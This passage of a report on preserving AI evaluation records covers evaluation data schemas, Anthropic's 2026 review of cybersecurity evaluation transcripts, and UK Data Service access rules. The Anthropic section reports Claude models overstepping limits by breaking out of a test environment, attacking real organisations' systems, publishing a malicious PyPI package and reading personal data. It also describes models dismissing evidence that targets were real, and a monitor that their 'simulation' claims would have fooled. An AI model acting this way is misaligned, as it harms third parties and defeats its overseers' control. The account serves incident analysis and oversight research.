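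Another analysis concerned perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. Engineers use it to check whether compression has damaged a model. The formula is e^(L/N), where L is the model's total prediction error on the text and N is the text's length. Some programs count the length in tokens and others in words. For Llama-2-7B, the same total error gives a perplexity of 5.47 per token and 8.79 per word. An engineer who compared the original model's per-token figure with a compressed model's per-word figure would see apparent damage even if there were none.

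In the most revealing analysis, the team tested three open models again on fourteen HELM benchmarks and compared the new item-level scores with the official ones. Three of the 42 model-benchmark pairs could not be compared, all on a benchmark that asks whether two product listings match. The official and new files each had 1,000 items with the same ID numbers, but no item had the same content. A newer version of a data-processing library had put the rows in a different order, so the same instructions had selected different products. Matching items by ID number would have meant comparing answers to different questions, but the team noticed the problem because each row in Every Eval Ever has a code computed from the item's text.

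All of the model Pythia-6.9B's official answers on a reasoning benchmark were empty and scored zero. The model had produced text, but each answer began with a line break, which the harness treated as the end of the answer. The converted records showed that the answers were empty, but the team had to go back to HELM's original files to find out why. An archive should therefore keep the original log as well as the converted record.

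On a third benchmark, WikiFact, about 92% of the scores agreed. The settings there make scores depend heavily on chance. If a model has probability p of getting an item right in a run, two runs agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 90.5% when p is 5%. So 92% agreement isn't evidence of an error, but readers can only work this out if the record includes the temperature.

The fourth analysis applied item response theory to three very different tests. This method, which comes from educational testing, uses the pattern of right and wrong answers to estimate each question's difficulty and each test-taker's ability. The items in Wordle Arena, a word-guessing game, were generally harder and more varied than those in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, which suggests that Wordle Arena will continue to distinguish between strong models for longer. This analysis, like the rerun,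 required item-level data, while the comparisons of cost and perplexity needed only total scores with good metadata.

### OpenEval starts from the test item

OpenEval centres on item-level results, which are optional in Every Eval Ever. Jiang and colleagues argue in *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (first published in April 2026) that a total score cannot show whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. A model may do well because it can reason, because it has seen the questions, or because the answers follow a pattern. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need to see which items each model got right.

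Each entry begins with the item as the benchmark's authors wrote it. The responses are listed under the item, each with the model, its settings and the exact input it received. Each response has its scores listed under it, with the reference answer, the name of any model that acted as judge, and the judge's checklist. Because the original item and the actual input have separate fields, readers would see at once how the three LLaMA prompts differed.

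OpenEval's website, *Item by item, toward the open science of AI evaluation*, has a sample containing a conversation from the WildBench benchmark, Gemini 3 Pro Preview's answer, the score of 0.78 that GPT-4o gave it, and the checklist GPT-4o used. Anyone who distrusts GPT-4o as a judge can have a person or another model score the same answer with the same checklist.

Jiang and colleagues report more than 160,000 items and 10.7 million responses from 444 models, while the website lists over 225,000 items and 8 million responses. The two counts probably describe different stages of the collection. Neither has a release number, so a researcher who cites "OpenEval" should include the download date.

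The team examined 567 MMLU items using 66 models from before November 2023, and 1,000 items from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor, using 72 models from after June 2024. For each item they calculated the average score and the discrimination, which is the correlation between success on that item and success on all the others. One MMLU item had a discrimination of 0.84, so strong models usually got it right and weak models usually didn't. Other items had values near zero or below. These items may have a wrong answer key or an ambiguous question, so someone should read them.

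MMLU-Pro had a smaller share of these doubtful items, as its designers had hoped, but many of its items were already very easy for the newer models. The comparison is weakened because the two tests were given to different models. When the team compared items of similar difficulty, MMLU-Pro still had a smaller share of doubtful items at most difficulty levels.

Jiang and colleagues give an example from bAbI Task 15, an older test of simple deduction. In a typical item, the model reads that wolves are afraid of mice and that Emily is a wolf, then has to answer what Emily is afraid of. They grouped the items by which models answered them correctly. If the test measured only deduction, the answer word should have little effect on the grouping. But all 240 items in one group had the answer "sheep", and 326 of the 329 in another had the answer "wolf". Some models apparently tended to name certain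 animals whatever the premises were. Jiang and colleagues treat this as a warning sign about the test, not as proof that it fails.

Earlier platforms such as OpenML already shared item-level results. The *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) criticises the OpenEval preprint for not crediting them, and says that reusing costly agent evaluations is the harder problem in 2026. OpenEval has fields for tools and external resources, but its published analyses all use question-and-answer tests.

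### Would releasing items spoil the test?

The obvious objection to OpenEval is contamination, since it publishes test questions with their correct answers. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* includes among its reasons for replacing the leaderboard's tests that newer models showed signs of contamination and that the tests had become too easy.

Jiang and colleagues reply that secrecy makes contamination harder to detect. A developer who knows which items exist can remove them from the training data. Outsiders with item-level answers can look for signs of contamination, such as a model that does far better on old items than on new ones. Jiang and colleagues also accept that test authors can protect items by holding some back, giving access only to verified researchers, or publishing after a fixed delay.

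The first part of this reply depends on developers wanting to filter. A careless or dishonest developer gains from the release, and outsiders can only investigate after the damage is done. The safeguards are more convincing, but OpenEval doesn't yet provide them. OpenEval promises on its website that all data are public and free to reuse, which suits old benchmarks that are already on the web. A laboratory with a private test would need a repository that requires a login and holds the data until a set release date, a service archives have offered for decades.

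The other objection is that sharing results takes extra work. Jiang and colleagues point out that evaluators already have the answers and only need to convert, check and upload them, and a converter does much of that. They admit that somebody must also coordinate contributors and pay for storage every year, which archives would recognise as the larger expense.

### Evaluation Cards: measuring what is missing

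A third project, from the same coalition as Every Eval Ever, measures how much documentation evaluators leave out. Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues (2026) combined Every Eval Ever records with descriptions of benchmarks and models in *Evaluation Cards*, and built a website that shows the gaps next to the scores. According to the EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer for AI evaluations*, the site never estimates a missing score and always keeps a developer's results separate from those of outside evaluators.

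The collection covered 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. Of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and measure, 96.5% lacked at least one of the few settings needed for a rerun, and 93.9% lacked the temperature. No record of an agent test included the plan or the limits of the run. Benchmarks were documented little better than results, with the median benchmark having information in 10.7% of the fields the project looks for.

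Independent confirmation was also rare. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result. Ghosh and colleagues could compare scores from several organisations on the same measure in 181 cases, and in 94 of them the scores differed by more than their 5% threshold. For the 180 pairs where both the developer and an outsider had published results, the outsiders' records contained 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers' contained 0.0%.

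These figures may overstate how often evaluators fail to report their settings. The project counts a setting as missing if it isn't in the collected record, even though a paper may give the temperature in an appendix that the collecting software didn't read. Ghosh and colleagues answer that any platform using the same sources would show the same gaps. That answer is fair for a leaderboard that has never published its settings, but less so for a long technical paper. In either case, readers can't compare hundreds of results using the current records alone.

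The developer was the only source for 15.1% of results on agent benchmarks but 0.8% of results on safety benchmarks, which runs against the usual suspicion of developers. But the collection contains only public results, so it cannot include confidential tests of dangerous abilities, where outsiders most need a second opinion.

### What archives record and these schemas don't

Both schemas describe how a model produced an answer in more detail than a survey archive would need. They are weaker on what happens to the record before and after the run. The comparison below uses version 0.2.2 of Every Eval Ever and version 0.1.0 of OpenEval:

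| What an archive records | Every Eval Ever | OpenEval |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent reference to the data | A unique code for each run, but no DOI | A code for each item and response, but no DOI |
| Who produced the data | Source organisation and its relationship to the developer | The benchmark and its version |
| Who deposited them | No contact details | Name, email and affiliation, all optional |
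| How the producer collected them | Model, access mode, settings, harness and version | Model, settings, tools and exact input |
| What each value means | Direction, type and range of each measure | Measure, reference answer, judge and checklist |
| Corrections | Proposed links to corrected records, and retraction notes | Version of the schema and time of entry |
| Who may see the data | No field | No field, since everything is open |
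| Whether the content is sensitive or dangerous | No field | No field |
| Earlier custodians | Type of source and date of retrieval | Link to the benchmark and time of entry |
| How complete the set is | Number of rows in the item-level file | No field |

Both formats have places for extra details, but without a controlled vocabulary no program could reliably search what contributors put there.

The missing access conditions matter most for auditing. ICPSR can list a study publicly while restricting access to its data. A laboratory might likewise want to publish the score, the checksum and the number of transcripts while keeping the transcripts in an enclave. Every Eval Ever has fields for the checksum and the number of rows, but its validation software requires every file mentioned in a record to be present. The format would need an exception for files that someone else controls, and a field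 for how to apply to see them.

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), advises evaluators to withhold details that could enable misuse. Neither schema has a standard way to record that someone withheld an answer for this reason, so a later reader could assume the answer was lost. Evaluation Cards attaches risk labels to whole benchmarks, but not to individual transcripts.

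The history of custody is thin because results often pass through several sources. For example, Every Eval Ever imports scores from LLM Stats, a website that gathers them from elsewhere. EvalEval's *Review summary*, which includes a discussion from 16 July 2026, lists 79 open comments on the schema. A proposed fix would name the original evaluator and keep LLM Stats as the intermediary. Other comments ask for a contact person for each set of data and a field that shows how it entered the collection. One user complains that an average over many tests looks the same as a score on a single test, so software has to guess which is which.

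The number of rows does little to show whether a file is complete, because an incomplete file still gives its own length correctly. To notice a gap, a reader would have to compare the number of rows with the number of tasks multiplied by the number of attempts, if the record contained both. In the WikiFact comparison, for example, HELM was set to collect five answers to each question, but the official file has only one. Such gaps would be easy to find if the record had a field for how many transcripts the run produced and another for how the depositor chose which ones to include.

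### Who supplies the records, and how long they will last

Most results in Every Eval Ever come from people who collect scores rather than from the laboratories that build models. In the May 2026 count, alphaXiv, a website for reading and discussing research papers, accounted for 71% and Hugging Face for 12%. Vals AI and Artificial Analysis, which test models independently, supplied under 4% each, and Stanford's HELM team about 2%. Among large developers, ByteDance's Seed team supplied 261 results, Google DeepMind 108 and Amazon's research arm 16. OpenAI and Anthropic are not listed as sources, although their models are among those with the most results from other organisations.

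The UK AI Security Institute isn't on the list either. The converter lets anyone who uses Inspect contribute, but that doesn't mean the institute sends its own logs. There are small signs of wider use. Contributors to Drupal, an open-source system for building websites, have proposed basing their own evaluation results on the schema. Hugging Face now asks benchmark authors to describe their tests in Inspect's format, and a new tool copies Every Eval Ever scores to its model pages. According to the EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face*, the tool handles four benchmarks so far. Developers can hide a score on their own model's page, but the full record remains in the datastore.

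Hugging Face hosts that datastore, but the company has no duty to keep it for 25 years. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* stresses that nobody can delete a record or quietly overwrite it. This protects the records from contributors, but not from changes in Hugging Face's prices, rules or finances. The links on the model pages also point to a Hugging Face address, so somebody would have to correct each one if the datastore moved. Using DOIs would avoid this.

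One such service, Papers with Code, closed in 2025. The website collected benchmark results from machine-learning papers, and some of its data survived in copies. Codesota's *LLaMA-65B* lists nine scores for that model with the source "pwc-dump", apparently an export from the old site. The row for MMLU gives the measure, a score of 63.4% and a link to a source. It does not name the harness, so a reader could not use it to explain the 48.8 on Hugging Face's leaderboard. Copies preserve only what Papers with Code collected, which was mostly scores.

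The simplest protection is for an established archive to copy both repositories every few months and give each dated copy a DOI. The data are open, so nobody would need to negotiate access. The cost looks small compared with that of rerunning the tests. Batzner and colleagues estimate that rerunning the tests behind the results they had collected would cost between $4,000 and $370,000, depending mainly on the price of the models. They assumed short questions and answers and left out agent tests, so the true figure would be much higher.

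Some models cannot be retested at any price. A proprietary model runs only on servers that its developer controls or authorises, and once the developer switches it off, nobody outside can test it again. Evaluation Cards has a field for whether a model or benchmark is still in use, out of date or replaced, but when Ghosh and colleagues checked, the field was empty in every record. Even a model that anyone can download may be hard to retest in the same way. The empty Pythia answers showed this, because the official run had used an online service and the rerun used local software.

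Once a developer withdraws a model, its saved answers are the only evidence left. Item-level files are optional in Every Eval Ever, so a total score may be all that remains for many older models. Evaluators who know that a model is about to be withdrawn should save the complete transcripts first, even if nobody has time to describe them properly until later.

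## Anthropic's search of its own evaluation transcripts in 2026

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment and reached Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic had saved the transcripts of its cybersecurity evaluations, and it searched them to find out whether its own models had done anything similar.

According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), staff began reviewing evaluation transcripts on 23 July and stopped all cybersecurity evaluations the same day. By the next day they had found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The review covered 141,006 runs, and the incidents occurred in six of them. Anthropic published an account on 30 July.

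In these evaluations, a model has to break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the company that built the evaluations, had noticed. The models attacked real systems while trying to complete the exercise.

### What the saved transcripts made possible

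The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions either. Without the transcripts, these incidents would probably have stayed unknown.

One incident did leave public traces, because the model had published a malicious package on PyPI, a public registry of Python software. *Edition 14* (Hakan, 2026) describes how a member of an online group identified the package, apparently in early August. By then Anthropic had described the incident, so people knew what to look for.

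How long Anthropic had kept the files also mattered. The earliest of these three incidents dated from April, and a fourth, found in August, dated from January. If the company had deleted its transcripts after six months, those from January would have been gone before anyone looked for them.

Until July, however, hardly anyone had read these transcripts. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Its monitoring was weakest for evaluations that outside partners had built. The saved transcripts let Anthropic discover the intrusions months later, but not stop them as they happened.

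### The transcripts that the July scan missed

In August, while assembling transcripts for METR's planned independent investigation of the incidents, staff found a set that the July scan had missed. These were from runs that also turned out to have had internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the July scan relied on "an agentic search", one done by an AI agent, because there were so many transcripts and the company wanted to disclose quickly.

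The missed set contained the January incident, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. According to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*, the model gained administrator access to a third party's system and read personal information about one individual. The July account was therefore wrong about the number of incidents and the date of the earliest. Anthropic also contacted the owner of the fourth system later than the other owners, more than six months after the intrusion.

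Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, roughly 3,400 times as many as in July. They included all transcripts from its Frontier Red Team, many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity, and records from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, picked out 9.2 million transcripts, just under 2%, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents again and, Anthropic reports, no others of similar or worse severity.

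This is reassuring, but it is hard to say how much. Finding the four known incidents again shows that the method can work, but four cases are a small test, and Anthropic already knew about them when it designed the search. The collection of 481 million transcripts may also not have been complete. Anthropic would need a list of every evaluation it had run to know whether any transcripts were missing.

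Archives keep such a list as a matter of course. The table shows what a simple catalogue could have contained for the January run, and how each field would have affected the July search:

| Field | Entry for the January run | Effect on the July search |
|---|---|---|
| Type of evaluation | Cybersecurity | Included in any search for all cybersecurity evaluations |
| Builder of the environment | Irregular | Included once staff had traced the other incidents to Irregular |
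| Model version | Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Included even if staff were also looking for unreleased versions |
| Internet access, as intended | None | Left out of a search for runs with internet access |
| Internet access, as checked | Not confirmed | Included in a search for every run without a confirmed "none" |
| Location and expected number of transcripts | Supplied by the harness | Staff could have compared the files they found with the number expected |

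The name of each evaluation's builder would probably have been the most useful detail to record. All four incidents came from evaluations by one partner, Irregular, and The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* treats this as a sign of a problem in the supply of evaluations. Anthropic had found three of the incidents by 24 July, and with the builder's name recorded, it could then have asked for every other run of Irregular's evaluations.

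A catalogue could also have misled the search. Everyone involved believed that the environment was sealed, so an honest entry for internet access made in January would have read "none". The catalogue would need one field for the intended setting and another for the result of a dated test, just as DDI keeps question wording separate from variable names.

Nobody could describe 481 million transcripts by hand, but one entry per evaluation would be enough for this purpose, and the harness could fill in most of it. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi quotes Anthropic's similar aim to "gather, centralize, and maintain logs for all critical AI development activities", and judges that the company is not close to achieving all of its related security goals.

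After the incidents, Anthropic asked outside testers of unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards to check that the environment is sealed before every evaluation, state which systems the model may attack, and monitor each run as it happens. The published list of practices doesn't include keeping the result of the check or supplying an inventory of runs. Adding both would take little extra work, since the testers have to do the checking anyway.

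### Why Anthropic changed its reading of the transcripts

In July, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". Its instructions had misinformed the models, and their written reasoning often described the real internet as a simulation. In September, it concluded that the models' conduct was also at fault. It identified biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic conceded that in July it had relied too heavily on the models' statements about what they believed.

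The new interpretation came partly from experiments that needed the complete transcripts. Staff could cut a transcript off at any point, change what the model had just seen, and let the model continue. They did this most thoroughly with the PyPI incident, which involved Claude Mythos 5.

One experiment tested whether Mythos 5 could recognise a real system. Staff showed each tool result from the incident, without the rest of the transcript, to separate copies of the model. The copies judged 79% of the results to be likely signs of a real system. During the original run, the model had clearly treated new evidence as real in only three places, about 1% of its actions. It seems the model could interpret the evidence correctly but did not do so during the task.

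Another experiment tested whether a different belief would have changed the model's actions. Just before the model committed to publishing the package, staff inserted signs that the internet was real. The share of continuations in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the test environment stayed at about 45%. If the false belief had fully explained the incident, that second share should have fallen. The model's beliefs did matter, though, because it always gave up its original route to publishing the package when staff inserted an explicit statement that a system was live on the public internet.

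The saved transcripts also weakened a hopeful finding from July. An internal research model, the newest of the three in that report, had stopped its attack when it realised the target was real. Anthropic had said this was consistent with more advanced models behaving better, but warned that three incidents were not a controlled comparison. When staff later let the same model continue from points in its transcript, it kept attacking in most of the continuations, so the original stop may have been luck.

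These results have limits. Other AI models classified most of the outputs, and staff could not check every classification, so Anthropic has more confidence in comparisons between conditions than in any single percentage. In many of the continuations, Claude also invented the replies from the computer systems. An outsider would need the models to repeat the experiments, but could dispute Anthropic's interpretation using only the transcripts.

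Anthropic also tested whether new monitoring software would have caught the incidents. A monitor that looked for sabotage and extreme recklessness in the models' reasoning would have missed the PyPI incident, because it relied on the model's claim that the environment was simulated. This is a good reason to keep network logs alongside transcripts, since the logs record which systems a model contacted regardless of what the model wrote about them.

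### One published transcript out of seven

The four incidents involved seven runs, because one model attacked the same organisation in four of those runs. Anthropic has published one complete transcript, from the PyPI incident, which covers nearly 1,900 actions. In July it had promised a lightly redacted version of that transcript and said it could not yet release the others without exposing the affected organisations.

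Readers of the published transcript can check whether Anthropic quoted the reasoning fairly and count how often the model dismissed evidence. They cannot do this for the four runs that, according to the July account, had the most serious impact. In those runs, the model gained access to a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. Nobody should publish such transcripts openly, but an archive could let approved researchers read them in an enclave.

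### The contractor conversations

Keeping transcripts doesn't help when a system never made the record that someone later needs. In one such case, Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on its human feedback platforms, where people rate and test Claude's answers. About 50,000 people had access through outside vendors and produced about 133 million exchanges. These details come from The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, which uses figures from Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), and thezvi gives the same totals.

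The cause was a label meant for internal use, which turned off both the blocking and the logging, so flagged traffic "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms".

Anthropic still had the conversations. It later ran Claude Sonnet 5 over everything the users had written in that period, and the model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave. Staff read the 62, along with 30 randomly chosen deliberate attempts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful of conversations might have had both harmless and harmful uses.

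The later scan is useful evidence, but it can't replace the missing log. It shows what a newer model flagged as dangerous in 2026, but not which conversations the original filters would have flagged at the time or what a reviewer would have done about them. Nobody made those decisions, so no archive could recover them. The reported checks also concentrated on transcripts that Sonnet 5 had marked, so they would reveal little about what it missed.

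An inventory of expected records might have exposed the problem sooner. Some people on these platforms were trying to get harmful answers as part of their work, so a log with no flags from them should have looked suspicious. Anthropic's February risk report had not considered the platforms as a source of risk. In August the company revised its estimate of the risk in February from "very low" to "low", and wrote that the discovery made it more likely that other unknown gaps existed.

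### Did Anthropic need an outside archive?

Anthropic found all four incidents without an archivist. It found the first three in a day, whereas a survey archive can take months to release a new deposit. Within six weeks of its first report, Anthropic publicly corrected the number of incidents and its explanation of them. A developer in the same position should search its own files at once rather than wait for an archivist.

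Giving outsiders access can prompt a developer to recheck its own records. Anthropic began its search only after another company's disclosure, about six months after the January incident. It found the missed set while preparing files for METR, whose request gave it a reason to look again. A depositor may likewise notice gaps when preparing a submission for GESIS.

Outsiders also have to accept the company's judgement of what counts as severe. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes further cases that the company considers significantly less serious, some involving US government websites. It omits the organisations' names and many details, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. This is sensible, but it means readers can't check whether those cases were less serious.

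Before publishing the August risk report, Anthropic had Mythos 5 review part of the draft with access to internal documents. According to The Next Web, Mythos 5 objected that the company had redacted an entire incident that was among the most informative about its models' alignment, and that it could have described the incident abstractly. Anthropic published the criticism and called it fair. An archive would routinely disclose such a gap with a tombstone page.

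METR's investigation could provide an independent judgement. An agreement that Anthropic announced in September lets METR see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and talk to employees, who may share confidential information. The initial term was eight weeks, with an option to extend.

METR does not appear to have published its findings by early December 2026. Its other work at Anthropic was on different questions. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal version of the Risk Report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but made no redactions. METR's November reviews were about automated AI research.

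The wider access should let METR test Anthropic's interpretation of the four incidents and look for others. But METR would be unable to tell whether it has received every relevant transcript without a list of the runs, which Anthropic did not have in July.

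## The UK Data Service: three access levels and the Five Safes

Like Anthropic's unpublished transcripts, some surveys at the UK Data Service could expose someone if released openly, because they record people's income, health and exact location. The Service still lets researchers use these surveys, with stricter access conditions for more sensitive files.

### Open, safeguarded and controlled data

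According to the UK Data Service's *Types of data access*, the Service doesn't own the data it provides. It agrees an access level with each dataset's owner and shows the level in the catalogue.

Anyone can download open data without registering. These data either carry no remaining risk of identifying anyone or come from people who consented to publication. Many of the Service's UK census collections are open.

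Safeguarded data are anonymised, but the owner believes that someone might still identify a respondent by linking the file to another source, such as a private database. The main version of Understanding Society, a survey that returns to the same UK households every year, is safeguarded. Users register, describe their project, accept a licence and download the file. The licence forbids them to identify respondents or share the file with unauthorised people, and they must delete it when the project ends. Some owners also want to approve each request. For more detailed files, the owner may require a Special Licence, under which users keep the data on their institution's equipment, open them only at an agreed location and confirm in writing that they have destroyed the data.

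The UK Data Service's *Research data handling and security guide for users* (2026) also forbids users to upload data to online AI tools without written permission, partly because some providers may train future models on it. Users don't need this permission for tools that run entirely on their own computers. A laboratory worried about contamination could use nearly the same rule for its test items.

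Controlled data are personal data in the legal sense, or are particularly sensitive for commercial or other reasons. They are detailed enough that someone could identify respondents, even though they don't include names. Understanding Society also has controlled versions. Researchers often want controlled data because they contain postcodes or grid references. Users analyse the data in SecureLab, the Service's enclave, and never receive a copy.

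### The Five Safes

The Service manages controlled data with the Five Safes, a framework for deciding whether and how to give people access to confidential data. *The Present and Future of the Five Safes Framework* (Green and Ritchie, 2023) traces it to a 2003 proposal for a secure research facility at the UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS). The proposal covered projects, people, settings and outputs. By 2008, ONS had added data as the fifth element so that the framework could also describe files that ONS published openly.

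Under "safe projects", an archive considers whether the proposed research use is lawful, ethical and likely to benefit the public, and what will happen to the data afterwards.

Under "safe people", users need the technical skill to analyse the data and enough training to avoid careless mistakes. The archive also needs some reason to believe they will follow the rules.

Safe settings covers the room, the computers and the software. A good setting prevents unauthorised use and makes it likely that staff will notice an authorised user's mistakes.

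Safe data concerns how much detail a file contains. An archive can remove names, group ages into bands or replace a postcode with a region. It should keep the detail the project needs and remove the rest.

Safe outputs covers the tables, graphs and text that researchers want to publish. A result can reveal something about a respondent even if the data file it came from never leaves the enclave.

An archive doesn't need strong controls in all five areas. Green and Ritchie show how it could release three versions of the same dataset:

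| Control | Open data | Licensed download | Secure facility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects | None | Online application | Application that a person reviews |
| People | None | Licence | Compulsory training |
| Settings | None | Online guidance | Isolated computer environment |
| Outputs | None | None | Staff review everything |
| Data | Full anonymisation | Little geographical detail | Only direct identifiers removed |

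Open data relies entirely on anonymisation for protection, since the archive does not control who uses the file or why. The secure facility can offer far more detailed data because it controls the users, the computers and the results. Ritchie has therefore suggested settling the other four Safes first and adjusting the detail in the data last.

That order won't always work, as Green and Ritchie acknowledge, because the level of detail is sometimes fixed. It often is in evaluation transcripts. If an archive removed every sign that a model had reached a real company's system, researchers could no longer study whether the model should have recognised it. The archive would have to leave those details in and rely on the other four controls.

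### A researcher in SecureLab

A sociologist studying whether moving house affects teenagers' education might need a controlled version of the Millennium Cohort Study, which follows people born around 2000. The UK Data Service's *Apply to access non-ONS controlled data* explains how to request it.

The sociologist must have a degree with a substantial amount of mathematics or statistics, or at least three years' experience of quantitative research. Postgraduate students apply with a supervisor. Every team member applies for accreditation and takes a course, with a final test, on data security, the law and safe outputs. Someone with legal authority at the university must also countersign each person's data use agreement, which binds both the researcher and the employer. The Service doesn't accept edited versions of the agreement.

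The project application explains why the research needs these data and how it will benefit the public. Staff check that the application is complete and feasible and, where necessary, review its ethics and methods. They then send it to the data owners, who usually approve it but can ask for changes or refuse. Some owners also reserve the right to vet drafts before publication.

An AI developer could misuse this power of refusal, just as it could misuse GESIS's requirement for the depositor's permission. An archive for evaluations would do better to agree the access conditions with the developer at deposit and let an independent panel apply them. ONS's secure service is only a partial model for this, because a panel can approve access but ONS policy still requires the data owner's agreement.

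Once the owners approve, the sociologist connects to SecureLab from a university-owned device that the Service has checked. Working from home requires separate permission. The data stay on the Service's computers, and users cannot download, copy, paste or print them. Users must not run screen-capture software or let anyone outside the project see the screen. SecureLab records everything they do there.

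The team can share unchecked results inside its SecureLab project area. To take results out, the sociologist submits a final version for output review, and two trained staff members check it. When the project ends, the Service keeps the team's analysis code and deletes its other files.

Penalties for breaking the rules range from retraining to permanent suspension, loss of research funding and prosecution. The UK Data Service's *Licence compliance policy* (2026) cites a maximum prison sentence of two years for unlawfully disclosing personal information from official statistics. People who promptly report their own mistakes may receive lighter penalties, but failing to report a breach is itself a breach. Users can appeal to the Service's director, who may reduce or increase the penalty.

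AI evaluations would lack part of this protection, because the criminal penalties depend on laws about personal information. A transcript that contained only a company's secrets or private test items would need other legal protection, probably a contract.

### How a reviewer checks a table

The simplest check is whether each figure is based on enough people. Users of safeguarded data check their own results, and the Service forbids them to publish any figure based on only one or two people. It recommends a minimum of 10 when they publish several tables from the same source, and some studies require 30.

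Secure facilities often set the minimum count at 10. According to the Department for Education's *Statistical disclosure control policy for DfE data*, ONS can release a smaller count if the researcher shows it is safe and the data owner agrees. UK LLC, a research environment for long-running health and social studies, is stricter. Its *Statistical Disclosure Control (SDC)* (2026) states that reviewers reject any output with a count below 10, including zero.

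In a made-up example with a minimum of 10, a researcher counts the respondents in two regions who have had treatment for alcohol dependence:

| | Aged 16–34 | Aged 35–64 | Aged 65 and over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region A | 14 | 31 | 12 | 57 |
| Region B | 11 | 26 | 2 | 39 |
| Total | 25 | 57 | 14 | 96 |

The table fails because only two people in Region B are 65 or over. One of them could recognise the other, or a neighbour who knew both had taken part in the survey could learn about their treatment.

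Deleting the 2 doesn't help. Anyone can recover it from the total for Region B, since 39 − 11 − 26 = 2, or from the total for the oldest group, since 14 − 12 = 2. The researcher can repair the table by combining the two older groups:

| | Aged 16–34 | Aged 35 and over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region A | 14 | 43 | 57 |
| Region B | 11 | 28 | 39 |
| Total | 25 | 71 | 96 |

Every count is now at least 10, at the cost of some detail about older people.

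A reader could still recover the 2 from the new table if an earlier article had reported that 26 people aged 35–64 in Region B had received treatment, by subtracting 26 from 28. The Government Analysis Function's *An introduction to Statistical Disclosure Control (SDC)* lists this kind of subtraction among the main risks, so reviewers need to know about earlier releases as well as the table they are checking. The Service releases only results that are ready for publication or a formal presentation, which leaves fewer versions to compare.

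Reviewers also check whether other statistics describe a single respondent. The highest income in a sample is one respondent's income, and an extreme point on a graph may also represent one person.

Checks of this kind would protect the people and companies mentioned in AI evaluation transcripts. But researchers studying a model's behaviour will often want to quote the model's output, and a reviewer cannot use a minimum count to determine whether a quoted passage contains a trade secret or dangerous instructions.

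### Delays, workload and automation

According to the UK Data Service's *Application turnaround times*, applicants can expect access in about three to four months if their application is well prepared and needs no changes. An archive for AI evaluations could shorten the wait by accrediting researchers in advance, since ONS accreditation already lasts five years, but each project would still need approval.

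Output review is much quicker. The Bennett Institute's *Running the OpenSAFELY Output Checking Service* (2023) reports that reviewers for OpenSAFELY, a platform for research on health records, received 447 requests between July 2021 and October 2022. The monthly number rose from fewer than 10 to more than 40. Reviewers answered 91% of requests within seven days and 49% within two. They also recorded how long they spent on 75 of the later requests. About 55% took less than ten minutes and about 95% took less than half an hour.

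These figures measure the time to a first answer, and a researcher may need several rounds of review before the results are released. They also come from reviews of tables, graphs and reports. A reviewer judging whether a quotation from a long transcript was fair to release might need to read much of the surrounding text.

Even short reviews take a lot of staff time at a large facility. ONS's secure service supports more than 800 projects, and two people independently check every output, according to *SOAR* by DARE UK, a research programme on the secure use of sensitive data. Smith, Albashir and colleagues describe manual checking as a major bottleneck in *Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs (SACRO)*, and their project developed software to help.

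The software flags possible problems, such as small counts, but a person still makes the decision. ONS has tested it in its secure service. DARE UK's *SOAR making research output checking faster and safer* reports that the Python version worked in early tests, but that the versions for the statistics programs R and Stata had compatibility problems. The Stata problems matter for SecureLab because a user survey found that Stata was the most widely used software there, according to the UK Data Service's *Access levels and conditions*.

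The Service began its own trial in August 2025 and planned to finish it in October 2026. According to the Service's *SOCRATES*, named after the project, every SecureLab output is still checked manually. The trial has £313,441 in funding from DARE UK and also covers the changes in rules and management that wider use would require.

### Can anyone measure "safe"?

The best-known criticism of the framework came from Australia, where governments were writing it into law. In *Not fit for Purpose*, two computer scientists and a privacy specialist (Culnane, Rubinstein and Watts, 2020) argued that "safe" is a position on a scale that nobody has defined. An organisation can call its data safe without passing any test. Cryptographers, by contrast, specify what kind of attacker a key should resist and until when.

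For the same reason, they wrote, the framework does not favour stronger protections such as differential privacy, which usually adds controlled random noise to results and puts a mathematical limit on what anyone can learn about a single person. Under the Five Safes, an organisation may choose a weaker method and still describe its data as safe.

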